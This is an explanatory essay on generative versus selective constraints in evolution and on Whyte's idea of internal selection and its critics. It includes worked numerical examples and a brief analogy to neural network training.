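# Generative and selective constraint in evolution, internal selection, and the comparison with neural network training

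## What is the difference between a form that is never produced and one that does not survive?

In evolutionary biology, a constraint is a factor that limits or biases the forms that organisms take as they evolve. Biologists use the idea mainly to explain why many easily imagined animal forms have never been found, alive or as fossils. The constraint is generative if no embryo ever develops into the missing form, whatever mutations it carries. It is selective if some embryos begin to develop into the form but then die, or grow up and leave no offspring. In either case, the form is not found among adults.

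The philosopher Ingo Brigandt recounts in *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability* that a 1979 paper by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the term "developmental constraint" widely known. Gould and Lewontin were attacking adaptationism, the habit of explaining nearly every trait as a product of natural selection. The difference between a form that is never produced and one that does not survive has a parallel in neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence. If a network never arrives at a certain solution, either its training could not reach that solution, or it could have but the measure of success counted against it.

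### Production and sorting

Biologists commonly describe evolution as two steps repeated in every generation. Organisms produce offspring that differ from one another, and some of these offspring then survive and breed more than others. In *How many processes are responsible for phenotypic evolution?*, Giuseppe Fusco (2001) calls the second step "sorting". Sorting includes natural selection, in which success depends on some feature of the organism, and random drift, in which a type spreads or disappears by luck. Sorting changes how common existing types are and can remove a type, but it cannot introduce a new one.

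A land snail's genotype is the set of genes it inherited. Its phenotype is what develops from those genes in a particular environment, including its shell, soft body and behaviour. Its fitness is its success in surviving and reproducing, which biologists often measure as the average number of surviving offspring that snails of its type leave. Suppose that snails with very wide shell openings dry out, while snails with very narrow ones cannot pull themselves inside. Snails with openings of intermediate width then leave the most young. This is stabilizing selection, which works against departures from an intermediate value.

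The last term is morphospace, a space whose axes are measurements of form. Three numbers roughly describe a coiled shell: how fast the tube widens as it grows, how far it lies from the axis of the coil, and how fast it moves along that axis. Changing these numbers can turn a snail's shell into a clam's or an ammonite's. If each number is plotted along one edge of a cube, every point inside the cube is a conceivable shell. Real species occupy only a small part of the cube.

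In 1982 the evolutionary biologist Pere Alberch set out two extreme explanations for the empty regions of morphospace, one based on selection and the other on development. He leaned towards development, and proposed a thought experiment that the philosopher Ron Amundson describes in detail in *Two Concepts of Constraint* (1994). Animals from one cluster in morphospace breed for many generations, mating at random and without competition, while chemicals that cause mutations increase variation as far as possible. If selection had made the gaps, the descendants should spread smoothly through the space. If development had made them, the descendants should fall into clusters again, mostly where clusters already existed, with a few small extra ones for forms that would have died in the wild.

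His design also included a log of the malformed embryos that died. An experimenter who removes predators and rivals still cannot stop an embryo from dying of its own defects, so without the log, a form that died early would look the same as one that was never produced.

### The 1985 definition

*Developmental constraints and evolution*, published in 1985 by John Maynard Smith, Alberch and other colleagues, contains what became the standard definition of a developmental constraint. In the wording that Amundson quotes, it covers two possible effects of the developmental system's make-up or workings, a "bias on the production of variant phenotypes" and a "limitation on phenotypic variability".

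The part of the definition about production is clear enough, but "limitation on phenotypic variability" is ambiguous. If variability means the capacity of embryos to vary, the phrase repeats the part about production. But it could also mean the variety found among living animals. An embryo that dies because its organs do not fit together reduces that variety, and the cause of its death lies in the developmental system, as the definition requires. On that reading, some selective constraints are developmental constraints.

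Fusco thinks the 1985 paper was meant to keep constraint separate from every kind of sorting. He attributes the later confusion of the two partly to research practice, because most studies examine adults, and a count of adults does not distinguish a phenotype that died early from one that was never produced. Laura Nuño de la Rosa and Müller (2024), in *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas*, find an older source of confusion. Gould and Lewontin had used "constraint" for limits on the power of natural selection, whereas Alberch and others used it for limits on what development generates. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller see the 1985 paper as a struggle between authors who looked for causes inside the organism and authors who looked outside it. The paper accepted that developmental constraints matter in evolution but urged "extreme caution" before attributing evolutionary trends to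 them.

On the two-step picture, development determines which variants exist, and selection then acts on those. Brigandt reports that many evolutionary biologists instead saw constraint and selection as opposing forces, with selection the stronger. If the two-step picture is right, that view is mistaken, at least for generative constraint.

### Richardson and Chipman's classification

In *Developmental Constraints in a Comparative Framework*, Michael Richardson and Chipman (2003) defined developmental constraints as those that affect the processes by which an embryo builds its form. They divided them into generative constraints, which limit the production of variants, and selective constraints, which limit their survival, with four subtypes of each. They added that the two kinds cannot always be clearly separated.

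| Kind | Subtype | How it limits form |
|---|---|---|
| Generative | Historical | The body forms and patterning mechanisms that a lineage already has limit the developmental pathways open to it |
| Generative | Developmental buffering | Feedback loops absorb genetic changes, so the phenotype stays the same |
| Generative | Genetic | Mutation and recombination yield some genotypes more often than others |
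| Generative | Physical | Physical properties of the egg, the embryo, its membranes or its surroundings limit or bias change |
| Selective | Horizontal | One pathway influences many developmental processes, so a change in it probably does harm somewhere |
| Selective | Vertical | A change at an early stage can have many effects on later stages |
| Selective | Structural | Selection works against forms that exceed certain physical limits |
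| Selective | Functional | Systems that have to work together limit how far each can vary |

Physics can impose both generative and selective constraints. The constraint is physical and generative when a sheet of embryonic tissue cannot fold into a certain shape, but structural and selective when a leg can grow too thin for the body it carries and the animal falls over. The horizontal and vertical subtypes are harder to classify, because the connections that make a change harmful are part of development, but the form is missing only because organisms that have it do badly. A horizontal constraint depends on pleiotropy, the effect of one gene on several traits.

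Toes provide a real example of each kind. Alberch and his colleague Emily Gale treated the limb buds of frogs and salamanders with a chemical that stops cells from dividing, so the limbs grew from fewer cells. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller report that the frogs tended to lose the first toe and the salamanders the toes on the opposite side of the foot. Species in each group have lost the same toes during evolution. The toes that form last seem to disappear first, which is a generative constraint on which toe is lost.

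In *Why five fingers?*, Frietson Galis, van Alphen and Metz ask why amniotes (reptiles, birds and mammals) have never evolved a true extra digit, though they have evolved various finger-like structures. Amniote limbs form at a stage when parts all over the embryo are influencing one another, so a mutation that changes the number of digits usually changes other things as well. An extra digit can begin to form, but selection acts against the animal that has it because of these side effects. This is a horizontal selective constraint. The two explanations can both be right, since the first concerns which digit a lineage loses and the second concerns why lineages do not gain any.

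Neither kind of constraint has to be absolute. Richardson and Chipman take a claim about constraint to mean that a particular change from the ancestral form has happened less often, or more often, than one would expect from the evolutionary tree and the selection pressures on it. In *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, Martin, Camargo and Louis study unequal production in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins's computer program draws from a short list of "genes". They find that random mutation produces some figures many orders of magnitude more often than others. A figure may therefore be rare even though it is no worse than a common one.

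The opinion article *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* argues that both "constraint" and "bias" misrepresent development's role in evolution. The complaint has some merit, because "bias" implies a comparison with a neutral supply of variants, which no real embryo provides. But whether a missing form ever began to develop does not depend on which word we use.

A generative constraint need not leave the organism worse off. Amundson separates a constraint on form, which keeps certain shapes from appearing, from a constraint on adaptation, which keeps an organism from being as well adapted as it might be. In his example, the leaves on many plant stems follow spirals that match the Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. G. J. Mitchison explained the pattern in 1977 with a model in which the growing tip and the existing leaves release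 an inhibitor, and a new leaf forms at the first spot where the inhibitor is weak enough. This rule produces Fibonacci spirals whether or not they are good for the plant.

Karl Niklas then simulated how much light the different spirals catch. A plant whose spiral catches less can make up the loss with longer gaps between leaves or a different leaf tilt, so Niklas concluded that the spiral was not strictly a developmental constraint. Amundson objects that Niklas was measuring adaptation. The spiral is still a generative constraint because the plant cannot place its leaves in other patterns.

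### A worked example with 1,000 eggs

Suppose an animal lays 1,000 eggs. Of these, 900 develop into the ordinary form A, and 100 carry a mutation towards a new form C. In case 1, development turns the 100 mutants into B, a form that already exists. In case 2, the mutants begin to develop into C and die as embryos. Nothing else kills any of the young in either case.

| | Case 1: mutants develop into B | Case 2: mutants begin C and die |
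|---|---|---|
| Embryos before any deaths | 900 A, 100 B | 900 A, 100 C |
| Adults | 900 A, 100 B | 900 A |
| Adults of form C | 0 | 0 |

Neither case has any adults of form C, so checking only whether adult C exists cannot show why it is missing. Counting all the adults does distinguish the cases, but only because the example fixes the number of eggs and rules out other deaths. In the wild, 100 missing adults could have died from any cause. Counting embryos distinguishes the cases more directly, since case 2 has 100 embryos of form C and case 1 has none. But someone must decide how far an embryo has to develop before it counts as a C, and biologists disagree about where production ends.

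A little arithmetic covers the cases in between. Let *p* be the probability that a mutant egg begins to develop into C, and *s* the probability that such an embryo reaches adulthood. The expected number of adult Cs is then

100 × *p* × *s*.

In case 1, *p* is 0, and in case 2, *p* is 1 and *s* is 0. If *p* is 0.1 and *s* is 1, ten of 100 mutants become adult Cs and the other 90 develop into B. If *p* is 1 and *s* is 0.1, there are again ten adult Cs, but the other 90 embryos have died. The number of adult Cs gives only the product of *p* and *s*, so to find each value a biologist has to look at what happened to the other 90 eggs.

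The cases also differ in whether the mutation persists. In case 1 the 100 B adults still carry it and can pass it on, so C might appear later if development changes. In case 2 the mutation is lost when the embryos die and has to arise again. Whether different surroundings could rescue C in case 2 depends on why the embryos die. Warmth would save embryos that would otherwise die of cold, but not embryos whose parts fail to work together. L. L. Whyte had this second kind of death in mind when he proposed "internal selection" in the 1960s.

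### The terms for training a neural network

A neural network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a single number that measures the network's error on its data. The usual method is gradient descent, in which a program calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The reachable set contains the solutions that a training procedure can arrive at from its possible starting points, given its rules and budget. A solution outside this set resembles a form that development never produces, because training will not arrive at it however low its loss would be. A solution that training can reach but does not keep, because its loss is too high, resembles a form that begins to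 develop and does not survive.

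## What did Whyte mean by internal selection?

L. L. Whyte (1896–1972) came to evolution as an outsider. He studied physics under Ernest Rutherford, worked in industry and banking, and wrote on the history and philosophy of science. In 1960 he proposed in a short note in *Science* that selection begins inside the organism, before the environment acts. That December, Lewontin, Caspari and Whyte debated the proposal in the same journal, in *Developmental Selection of Mutations* (1960). According to the philosopher of biology Caponi, in *Selección interna* (2008), Lewontin and Caspari thought it might be a new label for a familiar form of natural selection, while Whyte insisted that the two processes differed in kind.

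Whyte set out the argument at greater length in a 1964 paper, *Internal Factors in Evolution*, and developed it further in a 128-page book of the same title (Whyte, 1965).

Whyte wanted to extend the modern synthesis, which combined Darwin's natural selection with Mendel's genetics between about 1920 and 1950. In this theory, mutations are undirected, meaning they do not tend to arise because they would be useful, and selection by the environment gives evolution its direction. Whyte accepted the synthesis but thought it left out the structure of the organism. He wrote in his 1960 note that "the struggle for survival of mutations begins at the moment mutation occurs". Cells have to copy a mutation, divide with it and build an embryo with it before any predator or rival can affect its survival.

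Whyte first called this process "developmental selection" and later preferred "internal selection". A mutation passes if it is compatible with the organism's own structure and processes. He thought this selection could act on molecules, chromosomes or cells, and expected most of it during the earliest growth and the first cell divisions.

### The coordinative conditions

Whyte called the rules that an organism's internal parts and processes must satisfy for it to develop, maintain itself, move about and reproduce in some suitable environment "coordinative conditions". He assumed that these rules were mathematical, that they held for all life, and that biologists could discover them. In his view, each species satisfies them in its own way, and evolution is the change from one way to another.

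Whyte quotes the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's remark that if an organism were completely integrated, any mutation would be grossly harmful or even lethal. Many mutations are not, so Whyte's conditions, though strict, must leave some features free to vary, and an organism needs to satisfy them only to within a threshold.

The French anatomist Georges Cuvier had argued in 1812 that all the parts of an animal correspond to one another and contribute to the same end. Caponi notes that Cuvier, too, compared organisms to equations. Whyte added a requirement about development, that each stage of the embryo must lead to a workable next stage. In the book he treated this fit between stages as more important than the fit between the organs of a grown animal.

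Whyte denied that the conditions were products of past natural selection. He argued that if life could begin only where they were already met, selection cannot simply have made them. This argument works for conditions so general that nothing could live without meeting them, but not for the arrangement of a mammal's heart and lungs, which have to fit each other today because of how earlier vertebrates evolved. A mutation that disrupts a mammal's circulation violates a condition specific to its lineage, and violations of this kind may account for most of the deaths Whyte had in mind.

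Whyte explained how the conditions limit evolution by comparing them to a general equation, and each viable organism to one particular solution. He called the analogy "useful, but probably incorrect", and warned that an organism is an open system. A mutation disturbs the existing solution, and the mutant survives only if it reaches a stable new solution close enough to the old one for the transition to succeed. Whyte called the limits on these transitions "selection rules", a term physicists use for the rules about which jumps an atom can make between energy levels.

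A toy equation shows how the two requirements work together. Suppose that two traits, *x* and *y*, take whole-number values, and that an organism is viable only if

*x* × *y* = 12.

The possible organisms are (1, 12), (2, 6), (3, 4), (4, 3), (6, 2) and (12, 1). Suppose also that a mutation can succeed only if it changes neither trait by more than 1. If a mutation in a lineage at (3, 4) raises only *x*, the mutant is (4, 4), whose product is 16, and it dies. A single mutation that changes both traits can take the lineage to (4, 3), where it survives. The next solution is (6, 2), but reaching it would require *x* to rise by 2, so the lineage can only stay at (4, 3) or go back. An animal of type (6, 2) would be viable, but none can evolve from this starting point. Whyte drew a similar lesson in the book. As Caponi puts it in modern terms, the conditions determine in advance which parts of morphospace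 evolution can fill and in what order.

But the equation does not explain why the large jump fails. The constraint is generative if no mutation ever changes *x* by 2, so that no embryo starts to develop towards (6, 2). It is selective if such mutations do occur but the embryos die because the rest of development cannot adjust to so large a change. Whyte's discussion leans towards the selective explanation, but he also wanted his selection rules to cover which mutations a genome permits.

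### His four influences and three mechanisms

Whyte listed four influences on the course of evolution. The genome may partly determine which mutations arise, or how often. Some mutations may fail during the first few cell divisions, before the embryo shows any of their effects. Others may fail later, while an egg or a womb still shelters the embryo. Darwinian selection acts on the animal once it has left that shelter. Whyte called the first three influences developmental selection. He wrote that they were "separable only with difficulty" and that all three reflected internal factors closely tied to development.

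The book gives a different list, of three possible outcomes when a mutation breaks the coordinative conditions. The altered molecules may revert to their former state, or they may reorganize into a new state that satisfies the conditions. Otherwise the unsuitable configuration is eliminated. Whyte counted mutations that kill the animal before maturity or leave it infertile under this third outcome.

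Caponi argues that only elimination is selection, strictly speaking. Reversion and reorganization help supply the variants, and elimination could still act on variants if neither existed. He links the two to the repair of damaged DNA, which sometimes sacrifices accuracy so that copying can continue. He thinks later molecular biology has partly confirmed Whyte's guess. That seems generous, because repair enzymes act on damage to the DNA itself, whether or not the repaired gene will suit the rest of the animal.

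Caponi is right on the main point, as the earlier example of 1,000 eggs shows. If reversion restored all 100 mutants to the ordinary form A, there would be 1,000 As and no deaths. Reorganization into the existing form B would also cause no deaths, whereas elimination would leave 100 dead embryos.

| Item in Whyte's lists | What happens | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in mutation (1964) | Some mutations arise more often than others, or never | Generative |
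| Failure in the first cell divisions (1964) | The mutation arises, and the cells that carry it die | Selective |
| Failure in a sheltered embryo (1964) | The embryo begins to develop and dies | Selective |
| Selection after shelter ends (1964) | Animals less suited to their environment leave fewer young | External selection |
| Reversion (1965) | The mutation disappears before it has any effect | Generative |
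| Reorganization (1965) | The mutation turns into a different one that works | Generative |
| Elimination (1965) | The organism dies or is sterile | Selective |

### What the grouping cost him

Whyte had a practical reason for the grouping. In the early 1960s, a geneticist who never saw a certain mutation in living animals often could not tell whether it had never occurred or had killed every carrier within hours. The two cases are still different, but Whyte's definition does not distinguish them. His glossary describes developmental selection both as a selection of mutated genotypes by their compatibility with the organism's internal coordination and as a restriction, by factors within the organism, of the directions that evolution could otherwise take. If some mutations never arise in a genome, evolution is restricted without any selection, so only the second description applies.

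A bias in mutation also has nothing to do with compatibility. A fragile stretch of DNA may mutate often, nearly always with disastrous results, so mutation keeps producing variants that development eliminates. In the example of the eggs, a bias against the mutation would lower the number of mutant eggs, while elimination lowers *s*, the survival of the embryos that begin to develop into C. Whyte uses one name for both effects, so he has no way to say when they act in opposite directions.

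The grouping also made his evidence look stronger than it was. He answered the objection that nobody had observed developmental selection by saying that the elimination of harmful mutations was well known, and that there was evidence of genetic control over the rates of some mutations. Both observations were sound, but the first is evidence that some embryos die and the second is evidence that mutation is biased. Because these are separate processes, evidence for one does not strengthen the case for the other.

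Whyte's new claim was that the mutations which pass through development thereby help to steer evolution. He called the idea that harmful mutations kill embryos a commonplace of the 1930s. His paper is inconsistent about how elimination relates to steering. He insists at the start that eliminating failures and preserving successful novelties are distinct processes, and that "each can occur without the other". Later he argues that because elimination is known to happen, some degree of "permissive" selection must happen too. If this means only that the embryos which do not die survive, it is true but uninteresting. For internal selection to steer evolution, the mutations that fail must include some that would have taken the lineage in a direction that the surviving mutations cannot take it.

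The amount of elimination does not settle this. Caponi cites an estimate that about half of all human conceptions end in spontaneous abortion, and that genetic abnormalities cause at least half of these losses. At least a quarter of all conceptions would then fail for genetic reasons. But if nearly all of these embryos have the same few gross defects, their deaths may preserve the human form without having much effect on how it could evolve.

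Whyte blurred the difference between limits on which variants are produced and the death of variants during development, but the forerunners he quotes can be divided by it. T. H. Huxley thought it "quite conceivable" in 1888 that every species tends to produce varieties "of a limited number and kind", and that natural selection favours some of these and opposes others. Helen Spurway suggested in 1949 that a group of related organisms shares a range of likely mutations, and that this range may determine how the group can evolve. Haldane was instead writing about death when he considered, in 1958, that disturbing a developmental process might be more or less harmless in one species and lethal in a close relative. Ludwig von Bertalanffy had come nearest to separating the two ideas in 1952, when he named three restrictions on evolution, set by the variations possible in the genes, by those possible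 in development, and by general laws of organization. Whyte presented all four writers as leading up to his own idea, though the limits Huxley and Spurway described do not require any embryos to die.

### How he contrasted it with Darwinian selection

Whyte distinguished internal selection from Darwinian selection mainly by its criterion. Internal selection depends on whether an organism's parts and processes work together, while Darwinian selection depends on how well the organism competes and reproduces in a given environment. Internal selection usually acts early, but Whyte says that timing does not define it. An embryo that dies of cold, for example, has failed in its environment. Caponi gives the opposite case, a buffalo with a mutation that makes it bigger and stronger than the rest of the herd but incurably sterile. It is fully grown and well suited to its surroundings, but it fails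 because of a fault in its own development.

Whyte also held that internal selection treats each organism separately and usually gives an all-or-none result. In the book he compared it to St Peter, who judges each arrival without comparing it with the others. An observer could therefore detect internal selection by following a single mutant in the most favourable conditions, whereas Darwinian selection appears only as a change in the proportions of different types in a population. Embryo deaths also change those proportions, but Whyte regarded the resulting figures as "statistical book-keeping" for what had happened to individuals.

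This contrast is weaker than Whyte made it. If a badly coordinated embryo has one chance in ten of surviving, a biologist learns very little from following one embryo and has to count many. All-or-none death also isn't unique to internal selection. A dose of penicillin can kill a susceptible bacterium outright, whatever its neighbours are doing. The biologist Robert Hillman mentioned bacteria exposed to penicillin in a hostile review of the book, where he called Whyte's strongest arguments "his own misrepresentations of the prevalent theory". Hillman rejected Whyte's apparent view that competition and a high death rate were the dominant principle of the modern synthesis, and wrote that environmental stress is enough.

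Another difference, Whyte thought, was that evolution by internal selection could continue in a constant environment as long as new mutations kept arising. He thought it might also explain features of no use to the organism, such as some colours or the number of petals on a flower, which could follow directly from structural conditions in the genome. But if a plant has five petals because its flowers can only grow with five, no plants with other numbers had to die. The number of petals would then result from a generative constraint, like the spiral leaves that Amundson discusses, and Whyte was again treating a limit on what can grow as a result of selection.

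Whyte claimed that his theory was easier to support with direct evidence. Biologists cannot examine the fitness of animals that lived in the past, so they infer it from which types spread. That makes "the fittest survive" nearly circular. But researchers can observe and repeat the failure of an embryo in a laboratory, as geneticists had already done with lethal genes in insects.

The comparison is unfair because it sets living embryos against extinct populations. Biologists can observe external selection in living populations, and nobody can examine embryos that failed a hundred million years ago. The statement that well-ordered genotypes survive development was just as circular, as long as survival was the only sign of good order. Whyte partly admitted this when he wrote that the statement "will become a scientific hypothesis" once the coordinative conditions were known and supplied a separate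 definition of good order. His claim to better evidence therefore depended on conditions he had not yet found.

### What became of his forecast

Whyte wrote in 1964 that it should be possible "within a generation" to produce chosen mutations of known structure and watch some fail and others succeed in development. Once biologists at least partly knew the coordinative conditions and understood enough about chromosomes, they might be able to predict which class of mutations could survive development in a given species.

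The experimental part of the forecast came true. Biologists now routinely alter chosen genes in mice, fish and flies and follow what happens to the embryos. There has been less progress toward the general rules. Caponi, writing 44 years after the paper, reports that evolutionary biology had practically ignored Whyte's concept until a few authors revived it, and that it was still difficult to understand how the internal filter works. He expects insects and vertebrates to share some constraints and differ in others, so biologists will have to identify them group by group. That is much less general than one set of mathematical conditions for all life. The explanation that Galis and colleagues give for the missing extra digit also applies to only one group, the amniotes.

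Around 1960, biochemists were finding that the units of proteins and similar molecules were not in random order, and Whyte thought that such regularities would help to reveal the conditions. But sequences taken from living organisms have the same weakness as a count of adults, because they leave out organisms that died early.

Even without general rules, biologists can avoid the circularity that worried Whyte by studying particular cases. If a mutant embryo dies and its heart valves do not close, a biologist can describe the fault without mentioning the death and check whether other embryos with the same fault also die. Biologists can test internal selection this way one defect at a time, but Whyte had wanted a criterion for predicting in advance which mutants of any species would die.

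## Is internal selection a separate process or a kind of natural selection?

Whyte insisted that internal selection and Darwinian selection differ in kind. The zoologist Wallace Arthur, who revived the idea in his 1997 book *The Origin of Animal Body Plans*, defined internal selection in a way that makes the two much more alike. In his definition, which Fusco quotes, internal selection occurs when individuals with different genotypes at one position in the genome differ in fitness "because they differ in their degree of internal coordination". Arthur expected these fitness differences to stay about the same across a wide range of environments. Those caused by something outside the organism, such as a predator or the climate, should vary much more.

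In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology*, a review of Arthur's book, Korthof (2002) gives the example of a big animal with a small heart or a small animal with a big one. Either is badly put together wherever it lives.

### Arthur's two flies

Arthur (2004), in *Biased embryos and evolution*, illustrated the contrast with two changes in flies, which Caponi discusses at length. The first is a change in body size. When the air becomes drier, larger flies have an advantage because they have less surface for their volume and so lose water more slowly. If the damp returns, smaller flies may do better again. The second is a mutation that damages the joint between the wings and the thorax, the middle section of the body, and so impairs flight in any environment.

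The figures below are invented. Each is the average number of surviving young that a fly of that type leaves.

| Type of fly | Damp wood | Meadow | Dry scrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound wing joint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Faulty wing joint | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Small body | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Large body | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Flies with the faulty joint leave 60% as many young as the others in all three places. Arthur called this pattern a "flat transenvironmental fitness profile". Whether selection favours large body size, however, depends on the place. Large flies leave 20% fewer young than small ones in the wood, the same number in the meadow, and about 43% more in the scrub.

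Arthur's definition combines a cause, poor coordination, with a pattern, a difference in fitness that hardly changes across environments. The two usually occur together, but they don't have to. An animal whose heart is slightly too small is poorly coordinated, yet it might manage at sea level and die in thin mountain air. A mutant may lay half as many eggs as its relatives in every environment even though its organs work well together. Anyone who uses the definition has to decide whether the cause or the pattern counts when only one is present.

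### From "no continuum" to a continuum

In 1997 Arthur separated internal from external selection by their causes. According to Caponi, he wrote that these were clearly different and that there was no continuum between the two kinds of selection. A selective agent (whatever does the selecting) either is part of the organism or is not. Even then, Arthur accepted that the two kinds of agent were formally indistinguishable in the models of population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene frequencies change.

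By 2004 he had changed his mind. He still used the terms "internal selection" and "external selection", but he thought that purely internal and purely external selection probably did not exist, and that if they did, they were only opposite ends of one continuum.

The wing joint helps explain the change. A good joint is an advantage only where there is air to fly in and some reason to fly, but the advantage does not come from any special feature of a particular wood or meadow. Arthur described such differences in fitness as independent, or almost independent, of the environment. The word "almost" makes a continuum hard to avoid, because a difference can depend on the environment a great deal, somewhat or hardly at all. The 1997 definition already contained this idea, since it required only that the difference stay approximately constant. Arthur gave up the claim that the location of the agent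 divides all selection into two kinds.

### Had Whyte renamed normalizing selection?

Critics doubted from the start that internal selection was separate from natural selection. When Lewontin and colleagues debated Whyte's proposal in 1960, Lewontin and Caspari thought he had relabelled a familiar process, normalizing selection. In Caponi's account, which he takes from the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, normalizing selection removes unconditionally harmful genetic variants from a population, or at least reduces them to the lowest possible frequency. A mutation that kills every embryo that expresses it clearly fits this description.

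Whyte replied that natural selection depends on how types compare with one another, while internal selection tests each organism on its own. In his 1965 book he added that many of the types rejected by internal selection never enter population statistics. The statistical theory of populations therefore needed, he argued, a second theory of how individual organisms develop and how their development affects evolution.

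Population geneticists can say more about these deaths than Whyte allowed. Consider an animal that has two copies of each gene, and a mutation that kills only the embryos with two mutant copies. Let *q* be the fraction of all copies of the gene that are mutant. If the animals mate at random, a fraction *q*² of the embryos get two mutant copies and die. Suppose also that in each generation new mutations turn a small fraction *u* of the normal copies into mutant ones. The mutation stops becoming rarer when gains and losses are about equal:

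*q*² = *u*.

If *u* is one in a million, *q* settles at one in a thousand, which is the lowest possible frequency in Dobzhansky's description. One embryo in a million dies of the mutation, while about one animal in 500 is healthy and carries a single copy. A count of adults may leave out the dead embryos, but it still includes these carriers. A geneticist predicts how common the mutation is by giving the embryos that die a fitness of zero.

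The calculation does not explain why the embryos die. Whyte was right that population statistics do not answer that question, and right to want a theory that did. But asking it does not require a second kind of selection. A biologist can find that the heart valves fail to close, use that failure to explain the zero in the calculation, and still call the result natural selection.

In his 1964 paper, Whyte called developmental selection "a new type of natural selection", which extended Darwin's idea to the environment inside the organism. He granted that the extension was so natural that it might seem to involve no new principle, but maintained that it did because it depended on the structure of organisms. He also defined selection as "the differential reproduction of genotypes", which is a comparison between types.

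In the same paper, he considered a related objection, that nobody can separate the two processes because everything in the history of life interacts. He answered that scientists make progress by treating things as separate for a particular purpose, although nothing is completely isolated. That is a good reason to study failures of development on their own. It does not show that the two processes differ in kind, because biologists also study disease separately from predation, and both are causes of natural selection.

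### Fusco on the agent of selection

Fusco's 2001 article came out between Arthur's two books, and Arthur had commented on drafts of it. Fusco thinks internal selection has had trouble gaining acceptance partly because of the word "internal". He argues that the idea runs into a logical difficulty if the word refers to where the selective agent is.

Fusco first distinguishes two kinds of selection. In the first, the thing that does the sorting also supplies the standard, as when the mesh size of a sieve fixes in advance which grains of sand get through. The second kind has no such standard. When several chemical reactions compete in one vessel, for example, the conditions there determine which one prevails. An observer can describe the outcome afterwards as if someone had applied a rule, but it was not produced by applying one. He thinks natural selection is mostly of this second kind. Fitness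 is a measurement that biologists make after the event, and an agent of selection affects the result by setting the conditions in which organisms live and breed.

On this view, Whyte's picture of St Peter judging each arrival is misleading because it makes selection look like a sieve. The picture fits some cases better than Fusco allows. If every embryo with an open heart valve dies, a biologist can state that rule beforehand and predict which embryos will die. But the picture fits the faulty wing joint poorly, because flies with that fault leave fewer young but don't all die.

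Fusco's charge of circularity does not depend on this comparison. Poor coordination is the feature that makes some embryos do badly, so calling it the agent that selects against them adds nothing to the explanation. Fusco compares this to treating the peppered moth's colour pattern as the agent that selects the moth's colour. Birds that eat the more visible moths can be the agent, and colour is the trait they select.

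He then works through a case that looks like internal selection. An organism has one copy of each gene. One gene comes in two versions, X and x, and the rest of the genome also comes in two, Y and y. X works well with Y, and x with y, but the mixed combinations work badly, so selection favours XY and xy over Xy and xY. This is internal selection from the gene's point of view, because how well each version does depends on the rest of the genome rather than on the weather or predators. From the organism's point of view, natural selection favours some combinations of genes over others.

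Some invented numbers show what the first point of view adds. Let organisms with a good combination have a fitness of 1 and those with a bad one a fitness of 0.5, and let the versions combine at random. If 80% of the population has Y, the average fitness of organisms with X is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9,

and the average for x is 0.6. If only 20% has Y, the two averages change places. X can therefore spread in one population and disappear from another that lives in exactly the same surroundings. A biologist who looked only at the surroundings would have no explanation for the difference. But the calculation uses nothing except fitnesses and frequencies, so it supports Fusco's claim that the case is one of natural selection.

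The circularity objection holds against what Arthur said about agents in 1997, at least when whole organisms are compared. It is weaker against his definition, which compares genotypes at one position in the genome. Y is no more part of X than a bird is part of a moth, so Y can be the agent that selects X without circularity. Whether the agent is internal then depends on whether a biologist compares versions of a gene or whole organisms, so the distinction between internal and external agents can hardly mark two separate processes.

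If the agent of selection is always outside the organism, then something outside must select against even an embryo that would die in any environment. Fusco answers that every organism has to take in energy and reproduce in a physical world, and that badly coordinated organisms do this less well. This answer is consistent but explains little, because the embryos that survive face the same physical demands, so the useful part of the explanation is still the fault in the embryo that dies.

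Fusco keeps the term "internal selection" for a group of cases within natural selection. In these cases, survival and reproduction depend on how well the organism's parts and processes work together. He treats this as a measure of performance, like the rate at which a resting animal uses energy. In his final classification, natural selection has one branch that depends on the environment and another that is largely independent of it, and internal selection belongs to the second. Arthur reached a similar position in 2004.

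### Caponi's argument that fitness does not apply

Caponi prefers the first of Arthur's two positions. He regards internal selection as an evolutionary force in its own right, compatible with natural selection but not part of it. He therefore rejects Arthur's later view, shared by Kurt Schwenk and Günter Wagner, that internal selection is a component of natural selection.

Caponi's main argument concerns the meaning of "fitness". He holds that a type's fitness measures how successfully it reproduces compared with other types in the same population, so it can rise merely because a rival type does worse. The fitness of a lethal variant can never rise in this way, and a biologist can see that a dead embryo will leave no young without knowing how many the ordinary type leaves. Caponi concludes that internal selection neither produces differences in fitness nor presupposes them, and that it is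 a conceptual mistake to say that a fatal defect lowers an organism's fitness.

His premise has support from mathematical theory. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, writes that all measures of fitness ultimately arise from relative comparison. The conclusion does not follow, however, because one of the numbers in a comparison can be zero. In the earlier example of 1,000 eggs, 900 embryos of form A survived and 100 of form C died. Population geneticists find a type's share after selection by multiplying its present share by its fitness and dividing by the average fitness of the population. With a fitness of 1 for A and 0 for C, the average is 0.9. The new share of C is

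0.1 × 0 ÷ 0.9 = 0,

and the new share of A is 0.9 × 1 ÷ 0.9, which is 1. These are the right shares for a population of 900 adults that are all of form A. If half of the A embryos also died, the average would fall to 0.45, and the share of C would still be zero. C gains nothing when A does worse, because zero divided by any positive number is zero. That is a fact about arithmetic, and it does not indicate that a different process killed the embryos.

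A small change to the example raises a problem for Caponi. Suppose that one of the 100 C embryos survives and breeds normally. The fitness of C relative to A is now 0.01, and if half of the A embryos die, it rises to 0.02, as Caponi says it should for a type under natural selection. By his rule, a form of development that can reach the reproductive stage satisfies the coordinative conditions, so the other 99 deaths must count as natural selection. If the last embryo also dies, all 100 deaths count as internal selection, even though the same fault in the same organ may have killed the 99 in both cases.

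Caponi also holds that an embryo that dies early never enters the population, and so never takes part in the competition that natural selection requires. But a geneticist who counts only adults will still find a difference in fitness, because parents who carry the mutation that kills embryos leave fewer offspring.

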